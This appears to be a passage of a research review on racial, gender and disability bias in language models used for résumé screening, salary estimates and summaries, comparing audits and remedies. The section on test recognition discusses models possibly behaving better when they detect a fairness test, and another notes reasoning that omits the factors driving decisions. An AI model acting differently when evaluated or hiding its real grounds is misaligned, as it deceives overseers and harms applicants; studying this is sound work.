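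A model's preference for minority applicants would not cancel out discrimination elsewhere for each person. The model gives a bonus to anyone whose name suggests they belong to a favoured group, whether or not they have faced discrimination, and someone with the same qualifications loses a place. Gao and colleagues argue that a systematic preference in either direction fails the basic requirement of equal treatment. The employer also did not choose this preference and may not know about it, and it can change whenever the supplier updates the model. A preference for minorities on average does not protect every minority group either. In the 361,000-résumé study, GPT-3.5 scored women and Black applicants, taken together, slightly higher than white men, but it scored Black men lower.

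Small gaps matter more when many employers use the same model. An applicant rejected by a biased recruiter can try another firm, but a widely used model can apply the same bias at every firm that relies on it. If such a model had GPT-3.5-turbo's gap of 2.12 percentage points and screened a million applications from Black candidates, about 21,000 fewer would advance than if the applicants had white-sounding names.

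VoxDev gives a larger estimate for the United States. GPT-3.5's biases could help about 820,000 white women and 190,000 Black women, and hurt about 150,000 Black men. Dividing these numbers by the gaps at the 80-point cut-off shows that the calculation covers about 59 million white women, 11 million Black women and 11 million Black men. It assumes that GPT-3.5 screens all of them with the same cut-off, so it illustrates what a gap of one or two percentage points could do at national scale rather than counting people the model has already helped or harmed.

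## Why do audits of similar models disagree?

Different models have different biases, but audits of the same model can also disagree. Auditors choose the résumés, the prompt wording and the answer format, and each choice can change the measured gap between groups. One audit found almost no effect of race or sex in five models from 2026. Another found gaps of up to 12 percentage points in favour of Black and female candidates, in models that had looked fair with a simpler prompt.

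### Rating people and ranking them

Audits may disagree because models evaluate people differently when they rate them one at a time than when they rank them against each other. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) tested 14 models on requests for charitable aid. When the models rated each request from 1 to 5, Black claimants averaged 0.09 points more than white claimants, Hispanic claimants 0.06 more and Asian claimants 0.05 more. When the models ranked several requests together, Asian claimants placed 0.067 places below white claimants on average, or about one place lower in every 15 rankings.

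Only Asian claimants clearly did better in one format and worse in the other. The lower rank of Hispanic claimants could be due to chance, and Black claimants had no ranking penalty. Still, if the same thing happens in hiring, auditors could reach opposite conclusions about the same model depending on whether they ask for ratings or rankings.

### Forty thousand requests and no clear bias

Vohra and Ravikiran tested this idea in hiring, lending and medical triage, with 40,726 requests to five models: Kimi K3, Qwen3.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra. For each field, they put each of 40 names on each of 12 fictional applications. The models rated each application from 1 to 5, gave it a yes or no, and ranked applications in sets of four, with ties allowed.

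The researchers compared Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants with white ones, and women with men. They planned these four comparisons for three fields and three formats, which made 36 tests. None was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. The main test, fixed in advance, was whether Black job applicants did better in ratings than in rankings, and the researchers found practically no difference.

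In the yes-or-no hiring test, the models shortlisted 56% of applicants, and the rates for Black and white applicants differed by 0.2 points. The models made 600 decisions for each group (12 résumés, ten names and five models), so the difference is a single decision. The margin of error is very narrow, which implies that a name almost never changed the answer. The 12 résumés probably included few that were close to any model's cut-off, so this part of the audit provides little evidence about borderline applicants.

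Black applicants' ratings still averaged 0.047 points higher than white applicants' in hiring and 0.045 points higher in lending. Each difference would be statistically significant on its own, but neither is after the correction. The hiring gap equals one extra point for about one applicant in 21, and is about half the gap Lukk found. The data are therefore better evidence that any rating advantage is very small than that there is none.

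Vohra and Ravikiran planted disparities in the triage rankings. Their method detected those of 0.50 and 0.25 but could not distinguish those of 0.10 and 0.05 from zero. The effects in dispute are about as small as the latter two, so these results can't show whether they exist.

The equivalence tests are stronger evidence. In hiring, they ruled out a rating advantage of more than 0.084 points for Black applicants, just below Lukk's figure of 0.090. They also ruled out a ranking penalty of more than 0.052 places, which is below Lukk's 0.067. However, Lukk's penalty concerned Asian claimants, while these tests compared Black and white applicants. The researchers disclose that they collected most of the ranking data after seeing that their first sample was too small.

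The design could not exclude several other effects:

- In the lending and triage rankings, the audit would reliably have detected only penalties above about 0.13 and 0.23 places.
- Models might show a bias if they had to rank everyone without ties.
- Names were the only signal of race and sex, so the audit could have missed a bias that other cues trigger.
- Most of the models answered without reasoning first, and no prompt described an employer.

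Vohra and Ravikiran also reran Lukk's charity requests on their five models. Both results matched Lukk's in direction, but neither was distinguishable from zero. Something about the charity requests may produce the reversal, or the effect may be too weak for a test of this size to confirm.

### Ties, order and wording

When the four applications in a set were identical except for names associated with different races, the models ranked all four equally every time. They also tied every set in which only a hobby or a neighbourhood differed, but never tied a whole set when the applications differed in quality. The ties on race are therefore weak evidence that the models recognised a fairness test and hid their preferences. Identical applications deserve the same rank, and the prompt allowed ties, so these ties don't show whether the models have a preference in either direction.

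If an audit forbids ties, the model must put identical applicants in some order, and it may follow the order in which they appear. In the sets of varied quality, the applicant listed first gained an average of 0.11 places, or about one place in every nine rankings. In standardised units, that is nearly twice the largest effect of race or sex on the rankings, though the difference between the two effects could be due to chance. If white applicants were always listed first, an auditor could mistake this advantage for racial bias.

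Being listed later can also help an applicant. Roy and colleagues found that all four of their models chose the stronger of two résumés more often when it was listed second. Nemotron-3-Ultra and DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose it less than half the time when it was listed first. When the models picked one of four résumés, they chose the strongest most often when it was listed last. The two audits used different models and tasks, so neither supports a general rule about which position is best.

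Vohra and Ravikiran rephrased the rating and ranking instructions in two ways, and neither version changed the racial gap. The apparent penalty of 0.32 described earlier came from giving Black names weaker applications, not from the new wording. Having the models submit their answers through a software function, as an automated hiring system might, also made no clear difference. These changes did not alter the content of the request, and adding new content can have a much larger effect.

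### When the prompt describes a real employer

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) added details that a real employer might include. They used 111 real IT résumés and signalled race and sex with names and pronouns. Every prompt included one of four warnings not to discriminate. Without the added details, four open models showed racial gaps of about two points or less.

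The fuller prompts named a company, such as Meta or General Motors, and described its locations and culture. Some also said that only candidates in about the top 10% should get an interview. With these prompts, the same models favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Mistral Small 24B's racial gap grew from 2 points to 11, and the study's largest average gap was 12 points. Gaps between the sexes were generally smaller.

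A single change to the prompt could make the same model look fair or biased. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when given Meta's description and limited to a yes or no answer. Asking for a short explanation before the decision removed the gaps, but they returned when the researchers added the top-10% rule. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet for that last test because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly everyone.

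Meta's description contained language about diversity, which might have encouraged the models to favour minorities. Karvonen and Marks removed that language and found gaps of similar size. They also found that the models preferred Black and female candidates when given a description of Palantir, a data analytics company, and a job in Texas.

The models' written reasoning did not reveal the bias. The researchers found no mention of race or sex in it, either by searching for keywords or by having GPT-4o review it. They then examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's identity, and again found none. In one case, the model accepted Tamika Williams because her military computing skills were transferable. It rejected Todd Baker, who had the same résumé, partly because he lacked experience at a modern technology company.

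In *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues tested seven models on Karvonen and Marks's résumé dataset, with reasoning before each decision. Five models favoured women and five favoured Black-sounding names, by about 3 to 5 points. The researchers classed a bias as unmentioned if the model cited race or sex in no more than 30% of the pairs where the decision changed, and these biases met that criterion. Some models mention race more often than others. In one test related to race, Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned it in 67.5% of its answers and GPT-4.1 in only 6%.

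Results for Grok also varied with the audit's design. Arcuschin and colleagues found that it favoured Black-sounding names by about 3 points, but Gao and colleagues found no clear racial gap in the same model. Gao and colleagues used short profiles and no list of job requirements, whereas Arcuschin and colleagues used full résumés and a description of a software engineering job. Unlike Gao and colleagues, they also had a language model edit the résumés, and it may sometimes have changed more than the applicant's identity.

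### Why the two audits reached different results

| | Vohra and Ravikiran | Karvonen and Marks |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Five from 2026 | Eight from 2024 and 2025 |
| Résumés | 12 fictional ones | 111 real ones, all in information technology |
| Signal of identity | Name | Name and pronouns |
| Prompt | A few sentences, with no employer | Company details, a warning against bias and sometimes a top-10% rule |
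| Reasoning before the answer | Mostly off | Tested with and without |
| Gap in yes-or-no decisions | 0.2 points by race | Up to 12 points favouring Black candidates, generally less for women |

The difference in prompts is the best-supported explanation, because Karvonen and Marks changed the prompt while keeping the models and résumés the same. The models they tested also passed the simple test, so the two audits roughly agree when the prompts are simple. Nobody has shown that the newer models would have the same gaps with the fuller prompt. The audits have no models in common, and developers may have reduced the problem since 2025.

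A stricter cut-off could explain part of the change. Suppose a Black-sounding name adds the same small bonus to every score. The bonus changes the decision only for candidates just below the cut-off. More candidates score near the middle than near the bottom, so the bonus changes more decisions when the cut-off is near the middle. The four open models advanced between 86% and 95% of candidates in the simple test, so the cut-off was near the bottom. They advanced between 40% and 83% in the fuller test.

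This cannot be the whole explanation. Mistral went from advancing 87% of candidates to advancing 40%. If its scores followed a bell curve, moving the cut-off that far would multiply the gap by about 1.8, but the actual gap grew more than fivefold. The added details probably also changed how much race affected the model's scores.

The choice of résumés matters for a similar reason. Among 111 real résumés, some are likely to be borderline for any cut-off, whereas 12 fictional ones may all be clear cases. The results for Qwen3.5 show how this can hide a small gap. Across roughly 24,000 pairs, Gao and colleagues found that the model advanced Black applicants about one percentage point more often. Vohra and Ravikiran had only 120 yes-or-no hiring decisions per racial group from that model, so a one-point gap would have been about one decision.

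Pronouns could also strengthen the signal of sex, although they can't explain a racial gap. Results can depend heavily on which signal an audit uses. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes a study of 14.8 million prompts in which changing the signal for the same group changed the size and direction of the measured bias.

The warnings against discrimination might also have contributed, by making models overcompensate. The simple prompts contained these warnings too, so they would have had this effect only in combination with the company details. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) found that five models favoured women in a Japanese company setting despite an instruction to disregard names and gender. This shows that such an instruction doesn't reliably remove a preference, but not that it creates one.

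More context doesn't always change the result. Knowledge at Wharton's *how to detect bias in large language models* describes an audit in which the disparities remained when researchers changed the prompt, removed the interview transcripts or replaced a diverse district with a mostly white one. Researchers could find out which details matter by running Karvonen and Marks's prompts and résumés on Vohra and Ravikiran's models, changing one feature at a time.

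### Do models behave better when they recognise a test?

Real employers rarely receive four copies of one résumé under different names, so a model given them might recognise a fairness test and answer more carefully than it would in real use. To show that this happens, researchers need evidence both that the model can recognise a test and that doing so changes its decisions.

Vohra and Ravikiran showed the models the earlier requests again in a new session and asked what each one was for. When given a list of possible purposes, the models always said that sets of applications identical except for names associated with different races were tests of fairness. Without the list, they said so 89% of the time.

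| Set of applications | Called a fairness test, choosing from a list | Called a fairness test, in the model's own words |
|---|---|---|
| Identical, with names of different races | 100% | 89% |
| Identical, with different hobbies or neighbourhoods | 100% | 89% |
| Varied quality, with names of different races | 70% | 2% |
| Varied quality, with names from one group | 74% | 5% |

The last row contains no racial comparison, so the 74% are false alarms. The models seem to have picked up the answer from the list, so the 70% in the row above is poor evidence that they saw through the disguise. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) also found that the question matters, since prompts chosen because they worked well for one model could do little better than chance on others.

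Many hiring audits show the model one application at a time. When Vohra and Ravikiran did this, no model called the request a fairness test when answering in its own words. When choosing from the list, Claude Sonnet 5 identified it as a fairness test 10% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 96%. A correct answer shows that the model could identify the test when asked, but not that it had noticed while judging the applicant. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), which examined six open models, also reports a mismatch between what models represent internally about being tested and what they write.

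Lukk's charity test provides some evidence that models behave differently when requests differ in more than the names. The models had to divide $10,000 among four claimants. When the requests were identical except for names associated with different races, the typical model split the money equally every time. When the stories also differed, it did so only 2% of the time. The average racial gap grew from $36 to $121, while an equal share was $2,500.

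Lukk suggests that the models may have recognised the test or learned to respond carefully to examples like it. A simpler explanation is that an equal split is the right answer for identical requests. Vohra and Ravikiran's ties between applicants with different hobbies fit this explanation but can't confirm it, because the models called those sets fairness tests too. Part of the increase to $121 could also be noise. Lukk averaged the size of each model's gap regardless of its direction, so random variation between stories would raise the average even if the models had no racial preference.

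In *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, Gao and Kreiss (2025) asked six open models to choose pronouns for people with various physical features, and varied how much the prompt resembled a test of gender bias. Mentioning gender or adding an explicit instruction made the models use "they" more and "he" less. On average, about half of the probability moved from one pronoun to another. Gao and Kreiss call this change in behaviour "testing mode", but they don't claim that the models know they are being tested. The experiment involved no hiring decisions.

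Karvonen and Marks's results partly fit the idea that models hide bias when they recognise a test, since gaps appeared when the prompt looked more like real work. But even the fuller prompts contained an explicit warning against bias, which is a strong hint that the model is being tested. The models would also have to be hiding a preference for Black and female candidates rather than against them. None of these studies shows that recognising a test changed a hiring decision. Researchers could check for this by altering a model's internal signal of being tested while leaving the résumé and prompt unchanged.

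### What makes an audit credible

An audit is most informative when it copies the system an employer will use. It should have the same model, settings, instructions, job description and form of answer, with realistic résumés and a realistic number of places. A yes-or-no test, for example, is a poor substitute if the employer ranks applicants. The auditor should also report the share of applicants who advance, and include enough borderline candidates that a name could change the outcome.

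For the comparison to be fair, each group also needs the same applications and the same positions in the list. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), an audit of 18 models, ran each comparison of two résumés twice, swapping their order, and averaged the results. Auditors should recheck that the applications and positions match whenever they analyse only part of the data, since Vohra and Ravikiran's false penalty appeared in a smaller follow-up test.

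An auditor who finds no bias should show that the audit could have detected it. One direct check is to plant a known bias. Arcuschin and colleagues secretly instructed a model to favour or penalise certain traits, and their method found 85% of these biases. A placebo comparison, between groups that don't really differ, shows how often the method raises a false alarm. The auditor should also state the smallest gap the test could detect and whether a gap of that size would matter to applicants.

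Auditors can make it harder to pick a convenient result by choosing the main comparison before collecting data, correcting for the number of comparisons they make, and labelling any analyses they add later. They should compare the model's decisions instead of relying on its explanations, and include some tests that don't look like tests.

Finally, an audit report needs a date and an exact model version. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, tested how models chose start-ups to invest in and repeated the audit over 13 months. Suppliers had retired two of the four original models, and a third was no longer available through the same service. The fourth kept its name, but its pattern of bias had changed significantly. For example, its preference for founders from elite universities had shrunk by about a fifth. Facchini therefore recommends a new audit whenever the model changes, which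 requires suppliers to announce changes and identify the version behind each answer.

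## Do cues other than names, and outputs other than callbacks, show bias?

Both show bias, although its direction depends on the cue and the output. Most of the audits described so far changed an applicant's name and checked who advanced. But a college, an award or a way of writing can also reveal an applicant's demographic group, and employers ask models to suggest salaries and describe candidates as well as screen them. The largest test of salary estimates found lower salaries for women in all five models it covered, including one that had favoured women for interviews in another audit.

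### Colleges

Karvonen and Marks ran a version of their audit without names, using the prompt that described Meta. They added one line to each anonymised résumé, saying that the applicant belonged to a college's alumni technology network. They used Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black colleges, to signal a Black applicant, and Georgetown and Emory, mostly white universities in the same two cities, to signal a white one.

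All four open models advanced more of the applicants from the historically Black colleges. The table compares these gaps with the ones that names and pronouns produced under the same prompt.

| Model | Gap in favour of Black applicants, names and pronouns | Gap in favour of Black applicants, college only |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 2.1 points | 2.3 points |
| Gemma 3 12B | 10.3 points | 7.6 points |
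| Gemma 3 27B | 3.8 points | 2.6 points |
| Mistral Small 24B | 11.6 points | 7.6 points |

Colleges also differ in prestige and region, so the models might have been reacting to those differences. Karvonen and Marks found some evidence that race mattered. They used separate texts to find the part of each model's internal numbers that distinguished white people from Black people, and neutralised it. The college gaps then shrank to about two points or less, which suggests that the models were inferring race from the colleges and that deleting the names would not have hidden it.

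### Disability-related awards

Unlike the college test, which gave each applicant an equivalent line, *Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening* (Glazko, Mohammed and colleagues, 2024) gave one applicant more achievements than the other. The researchers added four items related to disability to a copy of a computer science graduate student's CV: a leadership award, a scholarship, a panel appearance and a student society membership. They then asked GPT-4 to rank the two versions for a research job at a software company.

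The longer CV should have won every time, but it came first in only 15 of 60 trials.

| Disability named in the extra items | Times the longer CV came first, of 10 |
|---|---|
| Autism | 0 |
| Deafness | 1 |
| Depression | 2 |
| Cerebral palsy | 2 |
| Blindness | 5 |
| "Disability", unspecified | 5 |

Extra awards unrelated to disability did not lower the ranking in the researchers' other tests, so length alone does not explain the result. GPT-4's explanations described the candidate as having a narrow research focus, or treated the awards as diversity work that took time away from research, although the research on the two CVs was the same. This suggests that GPT-4 may have been penalising advocacy as well as disability. A customised GPT-4 with instructions about disability justice put the longer CV first in 37 of 60 trials, but in only two of the ten trials about depression.

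This is a small study of one person's CV, one job and one model that is now old. The result for autism is still striking, because if each comparison were a coin toss, ten losses in a row would happen only about once in 1,000 tries.

### Dialect

Many Black Americans speak African American English, a dialect with its own grammatical rules. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) tested whether models judge people by it. They used 2,019 tweets in the dialect, each paired with a translation into standard American English. One tweet began "I be so happy when I wake up", and its translation began "I am so happy". They also used unpaired tweets in each variety. The models saw only the text and had to predict what the writer was like or what job they did.

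The models linked the dialect with jobs such as cook, soldier and guard, and standard English with jobs such as psychologist, professor and economist. How strongly the models linked an occupation with the dialect accounted for about 19% of the variation in prestige across occupations. The researchers repeated the test with other dialects, such as Appalachian English, and with text containing errors, and found that neither a general bias against dialects nor a bias against non-standard text could explain the results.

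In word association tests by Hofmann and colleagues, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 associated only positive adjectives with African Americans when asked about them openly, but only negative ones with writers of African American English. They also compared GPT-3.5 with GPT-3, an earlier model trained without human feedback. GPT-3.5's open stereotypes were much more favourable than GPT-3's, but its stereotypes about the dialect were about the same.

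This contrast means that a preference for Black-sounding names is poor evidence that a model treats Black applicants well in general. But few people write a résumé the way they write a tweet, and a model given only one tweet by a person can rely only on stereotypes to judge them. The finding matters more for tools that read applicants' social media posts or, possibly, score what they type to a chatbot. The newest model in the study was a June 2023 version of GPT-4.

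### Lower salary estimates for women

Salary is the output with the most consistent gap between men and women. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) took 2,484 anonymised résumés from a public collection and wrote twelve versions of each, one for a man and one for a woman from each of six groups: Arab, Asian, Black, Hispanic, Native American and white. They kept the work history, education and skills the same but changed the name and title, the pronouns, a line about affiliations and languages, and a few descriptive phrases. In one pair, Mrs. Emily Walker was an "understanding" professional and a "people manager", while Mr. Ryan Allen was a "technical" professional and a "technical lead".

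Five models read every version both as a regular recruiter who works under time pressure and has no training in avoiding bias, and as a senior HR expert who uses standardised methods and has had fairness training. In each role, each model estimated a salary, listed ten suitable jobs and wrote a short recommendation. The salary question came in three forms, bringing the total to about 1.5 million requests.

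When the models considered the whole profile, the man's version had the higher average salary in all ten combinations of model and role. The gap ranged from 0.98% to 2.82% of the women's average.

| Model | Men's lead, regular recruiter | Men's lead, senior HR expert |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | $1,130 (1.4%) | $829 (1.0%) |
| GPT-4o-mini | $899 (1.2%) | $756 (1.0%) |
| DeepSeek | $1,924 (2.3%) | $1,763 (2.0%) |
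| Llama | $2,082 (2.2%) | $2,715 (2.8%) |
| Mistral | $2,088 (2.1%) | $2,301 (2.6%) |

The men's lead remained when the researchers excluded very high salaries, trimmed extreme differences or changed how they averaged the results. It also appeared in all six racial and ethnic groups. But it is an average, and many of the women's versions did as well as the men's or better.

Telling a model to base the salary on the name alone made the gap larger in eight of the ten combinations. The model still received the full profile, and the instruction may have encouraged it to rely on the name, so this is a stress test rather than a measure of ordinary use. The senior role didn't reliably reduce the gap, and with the whole profile it did so significantly only for GPT-3.5.

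Differences by race were less consistent. For the regular recruiter, 19 of 30 comparisons between groups were significant for GPT-3.5, but none were for Llama. White and Native American versions tended to get the lowest estimates. However, when the researchers asked four models to identify the groups, the models recognised only 8% of the white versions and 48% of the Native American ones, but nearly all of the others. The comparison may therefore be between applicants with a clear minority identity and applicants without one.

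These estimates for a candidate were not tied to a particular vacancy, employer or budget, so they are not job offers. Most of the models are old, like GPT-3.5, or small, like the Llama and Mistral models, which an employer could run cheaply.

### The name or the adjectives?

The researchers wrote the descriptive phrases with the help of a language model and deliberately followed stereotypes, using words such as "empathetic" in the women's versions and "decisive" in the men's. A salary gap could therefore come from these words rather than from the applicant's sex.

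Keita and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with 300 of the résumés, using only white and Black versions. They made four versions for each race by combining a man's or a woman's name line (name, title and pronouns) with the "male" or "female" wording. In the formulas below, the capital letter stands for the name line and the small letter for the wording, so Mf is the estimated salary for a man's name with female wording.

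name effect = ½ × [(Mm − Fm) + (Mf − Ff)]

wording effect = ½ × [(Mm − Mf) + (Fm − Ff)]

The two effects add up to Mm − Ff, the gap that the main study measured. The table gives each effect as a percentage of the average salary for the original women's versions. All the wording effects are statistically significant, and an asterisk marks the name effects that are also significant.

| Model and role | Name effect | Wording effect | Total gap |
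|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, regular | −0.41 | +1.03 | +0.62 |
| DeepSeek, regular | +1.47* | +1.03 | +2.50 |
| Llama, regular | +1.33* | +2.34 | +3.67 |
| Mistral, regular | +1.19* | +2.48 | +3.67 |
| GPT-4o-mini, senior | −0.19 | +1.49 | +1.29 |
| DeepSeek, senior | +0.45 | +1.51 | +1.96 |
| Llama, senior | +1.99* | +1.68 | +3.67 |
| Mistral, senior | +0.47 | +2.85 | +3.32 |

In the four cases with a significant name effect, the name line accounted for 32% to 59% of the gap. That range probably overstates its usual share, because it leaves out the cases where the name had little effect. Averaged over all eight cases, the name effect is about 0.8% and the wording effect about 1.8%, so the name line accounts for roughly 30% of the gap. These results exclude GPT-3.5 because OpenAI had retired it.

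It is debatable how much of the wording effect counts as bias, because some of the men's phrases, such as "senior manager" and "board committee chair", describe experience that could justify higher pay. Even a model unaffected by sex might suggest higher pay for a board committee chair than for a people manager. The name effect is less ambiguous evidence of unequal treatment, and it is clear in three of the four models.

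The wording still matters in practice if men and women describe themselves differently, or other people describe them differently. Amazon's tool had a similar problem with verbs that were more common on men's résumés. Hiding every name would not remove this part of the gap.

### When callbacks and salaries disagree

A model can advance women as often as men, or more often, and still suggest paying them less, as several did in the test by Gerszberg and colleagues. Separate audits show a similar pattern, though the comparison is only suggestive for DeepSeek because the versions tested may differ. DeepSeek V3.1 favoured women in Gao and colleagues' callback audit, while a DeepSeek model in the regular recruiter's role in the salary experiment estimated salaries 1.47% higher when the name line was a man's and the wording was the same. GPT-4o-mini also advanced more women in the callback audit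 and estimated lower salaries for them in the main salary study, but its salary gap seems to come from the wording.

Other researchers have also found larger gaps in pay than in other outputs. Keita and colleagues cite a 2024 test by Huy Nghiem and others in which changing only the first name produced salary differences of up to 5% between groups. They also cite Sorokovikova and others (2025), who found the most bias in salary negotiation advice and almost none in answers to standard test questions.

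Nobody has established why the results for salaries differ from those for callbacks. Salary estimates may partly reflect what people actually earn. Women earn less on average, so a model that has learned this could predict a lower salary for a woman while rating her equally qualified. The form of the answer may also matter, because a dollar figure can show a 1% difference that a yes or no would hide. On a salary of $80,000, the gaps in the main study would be about $800 to $2,300 a year.

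The lists of suggested jobs showed much less bias. The men's and women's lists shared few exact titles, but in a small test of GPT-4o-mini, lists for a man and a woman overlapped about as much as two lists from the same prompt. The first job suggested for men was managerial slightly more often, by 0.5 to 2.0 percentage points, but the men's versions also contained more managerial phrases.

### Letters and recommendations

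People who write reference letters tend to describe women in communal terms, such as "compassionate", and men in agentic terms, such as "leader". Readers generally see candidates described in agentic terms as more hirable, according to research that Wan, Pu and colleagues (2023) review in *Kelly is a Warm Person, Joseph is a Role Model*.

Wan and colleagues tested whether language models do the same. They took biographies from Wikipedia, swapped the names and gendered words to make a male and a female version of each, and had two models write reference letters from them. They collected 6,028 letters from ChatGPT and 4,228 from Alpaca, an early open model. A separate program classified each sentence as agentic or communal.

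Both models used more agentic language for men. Given the same career, ChatGPT called a man "a standout in the industry" and wrote that a woman was "great to work with". In the women's letters, claims that the biography did not support were even less agentic than the letters as a whole. The evidence for a difference is very strong, but the difference may be small, and both models date from 2022 or 2023.

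The recommendations in Keita and colleagues' study seem to show the same pattern. In every model and role, the share of warm adjectives was 0.84 to 2.28 percentage points higher in women's recommendations than in men's, and the share of agentic adjectives was 0.33 to 2.09 points lower.

Here, though, the models were mostly repeating words from the profiles. "Strong" alone made up about 65% of the agentic adjectives in the regular recruiter's recommendations, and the researchers had inserted it only in men's profiles. When they removed from both recommendations all the inserted words that differed between the two profiles, the largest gap in agentic adjectives for that role fell from 2.09 points to 0.53. The warmth gap disappeared for GPT-4o-mini and Mistral, but 70% of DeepSeek's gap remained. In the experiment that separated names from wording, the name line had a significant effect on warm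 or agentic adjectives in only one of 16 tests, where the man's name line led to fewer agentic adjectives.

The models Wan and colleagues tested added gendered language to neutral biographies, while those in the later study mainly repeated gendered language that was already there. Together, the studies suggest how bias could pass from one model to another. If a manager uses a chat model to write a letter and it describes a woman as pleasant to work with, a second model that reads the letter might suggest a lower salary because of that description, even if her name had no effect. Neither study tested both steps together.

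### Summaries that change with the name

Many recruiters will read a model's summary before the résumé, or instead of it. *Small Changes, Large Consequences* (2025) found almost no difference in summaries by gender, but more frequent differences by race. For one model, Mixtral 8x7B, about 17% of the comparisons by race showed significant differences.

Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Tails*, examined nearly a million summaries from four models. They built 1,073 artificial résumés from official descriptions of job tasks, matched each with real job postings, and gave each résumé eight names covering men and women from four racial and ethnic groups. Each summary had three sentences of facts and a fourth on how well the applicant suited the job. The models had to leave out names and gendered pronouns.

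The facts and the average tone barely changed with the name, but the fourth sentence occasionally changed a good deal, mainly in the three open models. In Llama's output for a chief executive's job, an applicant with an Asian woman's name had "the ability to direct staff", while the same applicant with a Black man's name had "staff management" experience, which sounds more like something the person has already done.

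To see whether such differences mattered, the researchers had two models score applicants from 1 to 10. Suppose that *k* of an applicant's eight versions score at least 6 and pass. The chance that two of the names, picked at random, lead to different decisions is:

flip rate = *k* × (8 − *k*) / 28

If two versions pass and six fail, the flip rate is 12/28, or 43%. If all eight pass or all eight fail, it is zero. The table gives the averages for summaries that Gemma wrote.

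| What the scoring model read | Flip rate, GPT-4o-mini scoring | Flip rate, Gemma scoring |
|---|---|---|
| The résumé | 5.6% | 2.9% |
| Only the fourth sentence | 8.8% | 10.2% |
| The whole summary | 4.4% | 4.4% |

When the models read the résumé, some groups scored consistently higher than others. When GPT-4o-mini read only the summary's fourth sentence, which gives the verdict, no group had a reliable advantage, but individual results changed more often with the name. That system would have passed an audit of average scores. Results based on the whole summary were about as stable as those based on the résumé, so the main risk is that a recruiter or program will read only the verdict.

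Much of this instability has little to do with race or sex. Nghiem and colleagues ran every request twice with the same name. Of the cases where changing the name sharply altered the fourth sentence, 72% to 88% also changed sharply on the rerun. An employer could therefore find most of the unreliable summaries by running each application twice and having a person review those whose summaries differ, without knowing the applicant's race or sex.

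## Can the bias be removed?

Developers and employers can reduce the bias, sometimes to almost nothing in tests. But a remedy that works for one cue or prompt often fails for another, and some overcorrect and favor a different group. The most reliable method so far is to edit the model's internal numbers, which an employer can do only if it runs the model itself.

### Removing names

Removing names works if nothing else on the résumé reveals the applicant's group. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* tested this with 60 résumés in the standard Japanese format, each under 12 men's and 12 women's names. With the names visible, women scored about 0.14 points higher on a ten-point scale. The names were the only difference between the men's and women's versions, so this advantage almost disappeared when software replaced them with a placeholder. The test shows that the software found every name,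 but it provides little evidence about removing names from ordinary résumés, where other details may reveal the applicant's group. The placeholder also led GPT-4o to refuse 42% of the requests that contained it.

Ordinary résumés contain many proxies, as Amazon's engineers found when they neutralised individual terms. *Small Changes, Big Impact* measured how much a few of these proxies reveal. The researchers wrote 100 résumés without names for jobs in Singapore, then added languages, clubs, volunteering and hobbies typical of men or women from four ethnic groups. The table gives Gemini 3 Flash's scores for guessing each applicant's group, where 1 is perfect.

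| Details on the résumé | Guessing ethnicity | Guessing sex |
|---|---|---|
| None of the four | 0.13 | 0.47 |
| Languages | about 0.98 | 0.47 |
| Languages and clubs | about 0.98 | 0.77 |
| Languages, clubs and volunteering | about 0.98 | 0.86 |
| All four | 0.97 | 0.98 |

Across 18 models, résumés with details typical of Chinese men ranked highest on average, and those with details typical of Malay and Indian women tended to rank lowest. The researchers deliberately chose stereotypical details, so most real résumés would reveal less. Some details, such as a robotics club, may also indicate skill. But when the résumés differed only in the stated language, which no job required, the Chinese version still won most often in all four models tested.

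A language model can add clues to an applicant's gender that were not in the original profile. Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, gave five models 30 anonymous profiles from a German job-matching company and asked for a full résumé under each of 40 names. They then deleted the names and replaced gendered job titles with neutral ones. A simple word-counting program could still reliably tell which résumés the models had written for men and which for women, using small differences in the choice of neutral words with the same meaning. If applicants or recruiters use a chat model to write or tidy résumés, removing the names afterwards may therefore not hide the applicant's gender.

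Deleting more text eventually makes a screener worse at predicting callbacks, as Parasurama and Sedoc found.

Hiding names can also deprive a human recruiter of useful context. Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon (2015), in *Unintended Effects of Anonymous Résumés*, studied a programme in which the French public employment service randomly sent volunteer firms either anonymous or ordinary résumés. Firms that received anonymous résumés became less likely to interview and hire minority candidates. One reason was that the firms had volunteered and may already have been unusually open to minority candidates. The other was that recruiters treated a weakness on a résumé less harshly if they knew that the applicant belonged to a minority. A recruiter who saw the name might excuse a long spell of unemployment because discrimination could explain it, but a recruiter with an anonymous résumé would not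 know to consider that.

An employer that removes names from some résumés needs to remove them from all. In *Fairness Is Not Enough*, Webster (2025) found that Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored one weak résumé 8 to 24 points higher out of 100 without a name than with one. The score rose for all six combinations of race and sex he tested, so any applicant whose name the software failed to remove would have been at a disadvantage.

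### Telling the model to be fair

The simplest remedy is to add an instruction to the prompt, and it worked well in early tests. For Anthropic's *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, Tamkin and colleagues tested the company's Claude 2.0 model in 2023 on short scenarios about decisions such as hiring and lending, varying the person's race and sex. In some settings, the model discriminated for or against certain groups. Adding a sentence to the prompt, such as a reminder that discrimination is illegal, significantly reduced both kinds of discrimination.

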